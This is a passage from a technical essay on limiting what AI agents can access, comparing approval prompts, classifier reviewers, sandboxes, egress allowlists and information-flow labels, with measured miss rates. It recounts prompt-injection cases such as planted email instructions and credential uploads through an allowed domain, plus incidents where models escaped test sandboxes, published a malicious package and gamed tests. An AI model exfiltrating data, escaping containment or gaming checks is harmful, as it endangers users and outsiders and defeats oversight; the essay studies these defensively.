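A model can write a narrow policy for the blog summary because the user has already named the site and the file. If the user instead asks the agent to "deal with" the morning's emails, the model has to guess which actions the user wants, and neither better enforcement nor a more restrained agent removes the need to guess. The models that Yan and colleagues tested already made both kinds of error with file permissions, and an unclear request gives a model less information about which permissions the task needs.

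Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. In that case, the user might have wanted the messages forwarded. The model that wrote the policy couldn't read the email, and even a person who read it might not know whether the employee should receive those messages.

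Asking the user to confirm the policy helps in some cases. A user who sees a rule that allows changes to all of `~/reports/` may narrow it to one file. Confirmation requires one decision at the start instead of many during the work, but the user has to notice what is wrong or missing. The faults in Conseca's email rule, for example, are hard to see without testing the pattern on a few addresses.

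A correct policy also can't stop an attack that stays within it. Some of the attacks that still worked against ClawGuard changed the agent's judgement instead of its actions. One skill for reviewing how well websites appear in search results included an instruction to give any site about sustainable energy a high score without reviewing it. The agent used the same tools and files as it would for an honest review, so no limit on access could have blocked the attack without also blocking honest reviews. Shi and colleagues left similar attacks out of their tests, such as planted text that persuades an agent to choose a different hotel from several valid ones.

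Follow-up requests need new access after the agent has read untrusted material. Suppose the user reads the blog summary, then writes, "Send this to the author of the third post." Conseca would write a new policy for the request, but the model writing it couldn't see the author's address in the post, so the policy would have to allow any recipient or block the email. ClawGuard would have no rule for sending email and would ask the user. Progent could add a rule for the address the agent found in the post, subject to approval, but the approver would still have to find out whether the address belonged to the author or to an attacker who had edited the page.

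## Granting access while the agent is working

Anyone who writes a policy at the start of a task has to predict what access the agent will need later. The alternative is to give the agent little access at first and decide on each request for more when the agent makes it. An agent fixing the word counter could start with access to the project folder, find that the code calls an installed library, and then ask to read the library's files.

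Build systems like Shake can grant these requests freely because a fixed program makes them. An agent's request may come from a mistake or from planted text, so someone or something has to judge it. Designers have tried three main ways to do this.

| Who decides | What starts the decision | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a prompt | The agent's request | The command or path, sometimes with the agent's reason |
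| A classifier model | The agent's request | The conversation so far and a written policy |
| The user, by choosing a file | The user's own action | What the user wants to work on |

How long a grant lasts also matters. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code asks about a new website, "Yes" allows the site for the rest of the session, while "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting the company's staff approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

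If *G*₀ is the starting access and no grant expires, then after *k* approvals the agent has

*G* = *G*₀ ∪ *g*₁ ∪ … ∪ *g*ₖ,

where *g*ᵢ is the access added by the *i*th approval. This set can only grow, but each new task has its own needs. Lasting grants therefore build up excess authority even if every approval was right at the time.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

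These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are able to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is unsafe.

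Anthropic has also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. They watch for signs that it has gone off track instead of checking every step. Interrupting the agent can save a badly planned repair, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

### Allow-rules

Users who tire of approving the same prompt can write an allow-rule that automatically approves matching commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

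Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python` or `node`. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with rules, so between about 24% and 48% of active users had a rule that permitted practically any code.

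A rule that allows an interpreter grants more access than it appears to. Suppose a user gets several prompts for `python run_tests.py` and, to let the tests run without more prompts, allows every command that begins with `python`. The agent can now write and run any Python program without a prompt, so it can do almost everything the user can, except where a sandbox still limits the command.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside Codex's sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

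OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends more precise rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs the tests of a project written in Rust. Even this rule can be broad in practice, because the agent can edit the tests before it runs them.

Other users skip the decisions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### The study with paid testers

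Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous permission requests. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded the tester's answer, and the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that decides on requests in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode.

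| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers were also probably less careful than they would be in their own work, because they had no files of their own at risk and little reason to understand a project they would never see again. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to commands whose danger depends on the circumstances. Still, the gap is very large, and someone using an agent on a real project also sees many prompts in a row.

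Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and which sessions the safety systems flagged.

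### Auto mode's classifier

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes which actions are reviewed. Claude can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. The edits are exempt because the user can check them later in the version history. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, unless a narrow allow-rule covers them. Auto mode ignores allow-rules that it recognises as permitting any code to run, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

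The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which might include misleading text planted in a web page. Without these, it lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

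The classifier makes each decision in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer flags the action, the classifier then reasons more carefully about the same material.

| Test in March 2026 | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
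| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the branch's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

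When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false denial therefore usually leads to just one retry, although the new approach may be worse than the one the classifier blocked.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it has unsaved work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

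### Codex's automatic reviewer

Codex keeps its sandbox in place and requires approval only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the action. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this agent can read the main agent's messages and tool results and look up missing facts. This gives it more context but exposes it to planted text.

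Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer and got approval | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found another way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. Including other kinds, such as destructive deletions, lowered the refusal rate for prompt injection to 90.2%, but OpenAI considers many of the missed cases too minor to block.

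Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Some of that drop may come from the sandbox, which full access turns off. No attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so this test provides little evidence of what Anthropic's classifier adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

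If the reviewer wrongly refuses an action, the user can approve a retry, which the reviewer still checks. The approval covers only that exact action, which avoids the drift that comes with allow-rules. But the reviewer doesn't check anything the agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

### Ambiguous requests

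Ji, Li and colleagues found a much higher miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems). Each request made the user's aim clear but left out something important, such as exactly which items to change or how risky the change was. Claude Code took 253 actions that altered something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

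Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on overeager agent actions from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases where authorisation was hard to judge. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload and do not see the results as contradictory. Neither figure is the miss rate for an average user, which depends on how often people write ambiguous requests.

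Some of the misses happened because auto mode doesn't send the classifier edits to files inside the project. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the agent had to clean up old files or records and the usual command was unavailable, it often edited the files that record the system's state instead. In those tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. Someone reviewing the project's history would find such an edit, but perhaps only after another program had acted on it.

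The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones among the 160 that reached it. A stricter setting would not have solved the problem, because the classifier was already blocking many acceptable actions. When a user doesn't specify which records to delete, asking them is often the most useful response.

### Judging the effects of a command

A clear request can also lead to a command whose text doesn't show what it does. `make clean` normally deletes files that a build can recreate, but a project's makefile can define it to delete the source code too. An approver that reads only the command would have to make the same decision in both cases.

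*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a container with no network connection before deciding whether to allow it. Caper first saves the container's state. It then runs the command, traces which files it reads and changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

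The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, with the conversation but no report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with the conversation and the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

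The model could tell the harmful cases from their harmless twins when it had the report. Without the report, it prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless twins too. The auto mode result applies to Anthropic's design with other companies' models, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. The agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container. A hostile program could detect the container or delay its damage, and the tests didn't include attackers who adapted to Caper.

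### Choosing a file as permission

Yee (2004) argued in *Aligning Security and Usability* that many permission prompts are unnecessary because the user has already shown what they want. When someone selects a file in an "Open" dialog, the program needs access to that file and usually no others. Yee called this security by designation, as opposed to security by admonition, which relies on warnings and requests for confirmation.

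On an ordinary desktop, the file dialog returns the file's name, and the program opens the file using the user's general access to the disk. In Yee's design, the program starts without that access. The dialog belongs to the operating system and returns a file handle, a token that lets the program use the chosen file. The handle is much like Hardy's capability. Security researchers call such a trusted dialog a powerbox. The user clicks the same buttons as on an ordinary desktop and answers no extra questions.

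A user who chooses a file for a program knows why the program needs it. When an agent prompts the user for permission to read a library in a system folder, the user may not know whether the task requires it.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, locations and other resources. An app includes a camera button that the operating system draws and controls, and pressing it lets the app take one picture. To prevent tricks, the system activates the button only after it has been fully visible for at least 200 milliseconds, and no app can fake a click. After examining 100 popular Android apps, the researchers estimated that 95 could work this way without unneeded access. The other five needed permanent access for tasks that users don't start with a click, such as handling incoming text messages.

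Claude Cowork uses a coarse form of designation when the user chooses a folder for it. This works better for documents the user already has in mind than for the word counter, where the user doesn't yet know that the library matters.

Yee allowed for a similar exception. Search tools and disk utilities need access to the whole disk, and nobody could select every file for them, so the user would grant that access when installing them. A coding agent is partly a search tool, so the user can designate the files they know about, but the agent still has to request the ones it discovers.

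The method also assumes that a person makes the choice. An agent that controls the user's mouse could click the button or select the file itself. Codex still sends the user its requests to control a desktop app, even when Auto-review handles other decisions.

### Declaring access for one command

When Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode are both on, the agent now lists the network hosts each command needs beyond those the sandbox already permits. The classifier reviews the list and the command together. If the classifier approves, the sandbox lets that command reach those hosts until it finishes, and the next command must list any extra hosts it needs.

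For example, the agent might want to download the source code of the library behind the word counter's bug:

1. It writes a download command and lists `code.example` as the host.
2. The classifier approves both, and the command starts.
3. The site redirects the download to `files.example`, which isn't on the list, so the sandbox refuses the connection and names the host in the result.
4. The agent adds `files.example` and submits the command again.
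5. The classifier approves the new list, and the download succeeds.

This approach applies Nix's rule about declared inputs to a single command instead of the whole task. The agent couldn't have listed `code.example` when the user reported the bug, but it can once it has found the library. Evans followed the same routine with paperjam, where each failure revealed a missing input, but here the agent does the work and the error message identifies exactly what is missing.

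In manual mode, Claude Code instead pauses the command while the user decides whether to allow a new host, much as Shake suspends a build step. The newer method restarts the command, as Bazel does. Restarting is harmless for a download but not for every command.

For command *i*, the network access is

*G*ᵢ = *B* ∪ *D*ᵢ,

where *B* is what the sandbox always permits and *D*ᵢ is the list for that command. Unlike the access that builds up through lasting approvals, *D*ᵢ disappears when the command ends. A command with such a list also has to go through the classifier even if an allow-rule would normally approve it. Hosts that the user has explicitly blocked stay blocked, and an administrator can prevent agents from adding any.

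In a Nix build, a person usually writes the recipe, and the builder can't change it. Here the agent writes the list of hosts for its own command, so the protection depends on the classifier noticing an unsuitable host. The error rates from March 2026 predate this feature, so they don't show how well the classifier does this. The lists also cover only network access. Unless the user has restricted reads, a command approved for one harmless-looking host can read almost any file on the computer while that connection is available.

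## Letting an agent read widely while limiting what can leave

Some designers restrict what information can leave the sandbox instead of trying to list what an agent may read. The agent fixing the word counter could then open the installed library without asking anyone.

This strategy lets an agent read more than its task requires and tries to make that extra access harmless. It also needs fewer decisions, because an agent may read hundreds of files in a task but often has little reason to contact an outside server, as Bühler and colleagues found in their recordings.

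### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker who can only plant text needs the agent to have access to private data, read the planted text, and be able to send data somewhere the attacker can see. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes this kind of attacker, who can tamper with some of what the agent's tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls.

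A single tool can meet two of the conditions. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search brings in text from strangers and may have effects strangers can see, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics. An agent could leak a password just by requesting a web address that contains it.

Removing any one condition stops this attack, but each removal rules out different work.

| Condition removed | Work that remains possible | Harm that remains possible |
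|---|---|---|
| Private data | Repairing a public project, with full use of the web | Attacks on outside systems, a bad repair |
| Untrusted content | Turning the user's own notes into a report | Mistakes by the model, a harmful prompt that the user pastes |
| A way out | Repairing a project with tools already installed | Damage to the user's files, a secret left in a file that the user later publishes |

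Untrusted content is hard to remove, since other people wrote the library's documentation and most of the user's emails. Removing it also doesn't prevent every leak. For example, an OpenAI agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without any attacker being involved. Private data is hard to remove too, because the task is often about that data, as with a tax return.

Outbound access is usually the easiest capability to remove from a programming agent, as Liu and Han's tests without web access suggest. An agent that answers email can't work without it, because it has to send messages.

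### Closing the network and reopening parts of it

OpenAI's settings for Codex let a user limit egress in stages. In the first stage, which is the default, commands that Codex runs have no network access. The cloud version begins with a setup phase that can use the network and any configured passwords to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the passwords and starts the agent, which is offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Nix similarly separates downloading source code from compiling it.

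If the agent needs a website, the user can turn on the network and send its traffic through a filtering proxy. On a local machine, these are separate settings. Turning on only the network lets commands contact any site directly. If the proxy is also on, commands can't contact an outside site until the user lists it.

The next stage is the list of permitted domains. In Codex, a rule for `example.com` covers only that exact domain, while `*.example.com` covers its subdomains but not `example.com` itself. A rule that forbids a site overrides any rule that permits it.

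The owner of a domain decides which machine its name leads to, so an attacker could trick a domain filter by pointing a name at a database inside the user's company. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the name could lead somewhere else by the time the command connects.

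Finally, the user can keep passwords and keys outside the sandbox, so that fewer secrets can leak through a permitted connection. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the host computer and gives the virtual machine a session token with narrower permissions. Revoking that token shuts out a compromised session without revoking the user's own credentials.

An agent can read about a wide range of subjects even when the commands it runs have no network access. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat these results as untrusted, because an indexed page can contain planted instructions.

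### Credentials sent at the user's request

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted a deceptive prompt into Claude, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in nearly every run. The exercise shows why limits on what an agent can send out should not depend on who gave the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the credentials.

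The company concluded that only limits around the agent could have stopped the leak. Either a file boundary or a network rule would have been enough.

The word "only" may be slightly too strong. OpenAI's automatic reviewer looks specifically for attempts to find credentials or send out data, and a reviewer with a fixed rule against such uploads might have refused this one whatever the user had asked. But a reviewing model misses some uploads that would be impossible if the agent couldn't open the file.

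The prompt was also hard to contain. When the researchers shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### A leak through a permitted domain

Cowork's virtual machine needs access to `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. An outside party reported an attack that used this connection. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

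Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers it better understood as a "capability grant". If *D* is the set of permitted domains and *F*(*d*) is everything that a request to domain *d* can do, the user has granted

*E* = ⋃ *F*(*d*), for every *d* in *D*.

A single entry can therefore grant a lot of access. GitHub and Google, for example, let customers store files through domains on Cursor's default list. An attacker with an account could use either service much as the attacker in this case used Anthropic's.

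Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's session token. The proxy has to run inside the machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. Anthropic could write this rule because it runs the service and issued the token. To allow downloads from another site but block uploads, a user would need a proxy that could read encrypted requests and tell the two apart.

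### Labels on data with FIDES

A network filter does little to stop an agent from emailing a password to a stranger if the agent needs the same email service to send a summary to the user's manager. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data, tracks them as the data move and checks them before the agent acts. CaMeL tracks values in a similar way. Christodorescu and colleagues found that most of the 11 real attacks they examined violated the principle of secure information flow.

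Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES to apply this method to agents. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it, and an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted. When a result draws on two pieces of data with permitted readers *S*₁ and *S*₂, its permitted readers are

*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

The result counts as trusted only if both sources were trusted.

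FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. The trust rule allows an action with consequences, such as sending an email, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise two emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The user and the manager may read both emails, Ana may read only the first, and Ben may read only the second. The second email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest email to an attacker.

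An ordinary agent would read both emails directly, so all its later decisions would count as untrusted. The trust rule would then block the message to the attacker, but it would also block the one to the manager, and that second block would be a false denial. FIDES avoids this by keeping the untrusted text in memory and giving the planning model only placeholders.

| Step | What the planning model receives | Labels on the data |
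|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | `email_1` and `email_2` | Untrusted; readers as above |
| Have a second model, which has no tools, summarise them | `summary` | Untrusted; readers are the user and the manager |
| Send `summary` to the manager | Confirmation | The recipient came from the user's request, so it is trusted |

FIDES can allow the last step because its rule for messages requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body. The manager is also allowed to read the summary, while Ana, Ben and the attacker are not. The hidden instruction could still make the second model write a false or empty summary.

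This task suits FIDES because the same tool calls work whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, and they resemble build steps with static dependencies. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the planning model has to learn whether it does. The second model can answer yes or no, and a policy can allow this because the attacker then controls only one bit of information. Carrying out whatever an email asks would require letting much more information from the email reach the planning model.

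### The effect of labels on task success

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

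Averaged over the four settings, the rules reduced the ordinary agent's success rate from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50% under the same rules. On this benchmark, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without the rules and never against either agent with them.

Newer models would probably lose less performance. GPT-4o sometimes confused the placeholder names, and FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. But the rules themselves cause some failures. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule prevents. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

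Labels also have to be accurate, and someone has to decide how finely to apply them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which results draw on so many sources that every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking becomes useless. FIDES reduces this by hiding data in placeholders.

Even with perfect labels, FIDES restricts only the direct movement of data. If the agent books a public meeting room only when a private email mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues allow such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private.

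The system in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tracks more of this indirect influence, including paraphrases and information that an agent saves in memory for a later session. In 400 test scenarios, it was substantially better than FIDES at finding flows between sources and exits. However, it analyses runs after they finish, so, like Rattle, it can reveal a leak but not block it.

FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted, so in the February exercise its trust rule would have accepted the pasted prompt, and only the confidentiality rule could have blocked the upload. That rule works only if the agent uses separate tools to read and to send. If a single shell command reads a file and uploads it, the contents never become a labelled argument that FIDES can check, so a coding agent with a shell would still need a sandbox.

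Microsoft (2026) has included FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

### Checking the result instead of the inputs

A fixed-output derivation in Nix can read from any site because its author has stated the hash of the result. An agent could have the same freedom if its user could check its result as strictly.

Most tasks, such as planning a holiday or writing a summary, have no such check, because a user can state the hash of a result only if someone has already produced it. In that case the agent only has to fetch it. A hash check can still help with part of a task, for example when the agent downloads a version of a library whose hash the project has already recorded.

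Some tasks have a weaker check that accepts many different results.

| Check | What it accepts | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stated in advance | One exact file | The author may have recorded the hash of a bad file |
| Formal proof | Any valid proof of the stated claim | The claim may not be what the user meant |
| Test suite | Any program that passes the tests | The program may fail in cases that nobody tested |

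A formal proof is the check most similar to the hash. A fixed program, the proof checker, verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether the agent got the idea from a textbook or an attacker's website. For the word counter, the user could require a proof that the program always counts the unbroken runs of characters between spaces and line breaks. A patch that only subtracted one from some totals would fail. Few users write requirements this exact, and most programs don't have them.

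Tests are more common, but an agent can more easily pass them without doing the work correctly, and it may be able to edit them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem in training, where a model can learn to earn rewards without doing the assigned task. In a spring 2026 review, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from such loopholes to broken tasks. Specialists wrote the automatic checks in those environments, so an ordinary project's tests probably have gaps too.

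Checking an agent's output also doesn't keep data private. An agent could produce a correct proof and upload the user's keys during the same run. Nix's downloading steps can leak data in the same way. Output checks can therefore replace some limits on what an agent reads, but the limits on what it sends are still needed.

### Tests with an open connection

Blocking network access offers no protection if the block isn't actually in place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

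According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the open connection. The written description of the test omitted the setting that mattered, as did the Nix derivation that could return 4 or 5.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. Claude then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The test environment held none of that company's data, so keeping private data out of a sandbox doesn't protect outsiders if the agent can reach them.

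Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended. It also found that the models disregarded evidence that the systems were real, and it considers isolation only one of several necessary protections.

Reviewing the records afterwards was slow and incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. A fourth incident dated from January, but the company didn't find it until August, in a set of runs the first search had missed.

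Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. The partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its settings and then by trying to escape under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that there is no internet, since that may be false.

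Even correct settings can fail to contain an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

### Training with a stored copy of the web

Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. The models use a stored version of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

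A stored collection of web pages lets a model read widely without contacting the sites themselves. Like a Nix build, this separates fetching the inputs from using them, but the collection can be far larger than any one task needs, so nobody has to predict which pages the model will open. A stored page can still mislead the model, and the model can't look up anything missing from the collection.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundary. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of findings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The rule covers models in development, and customers' agents can still use the live web.
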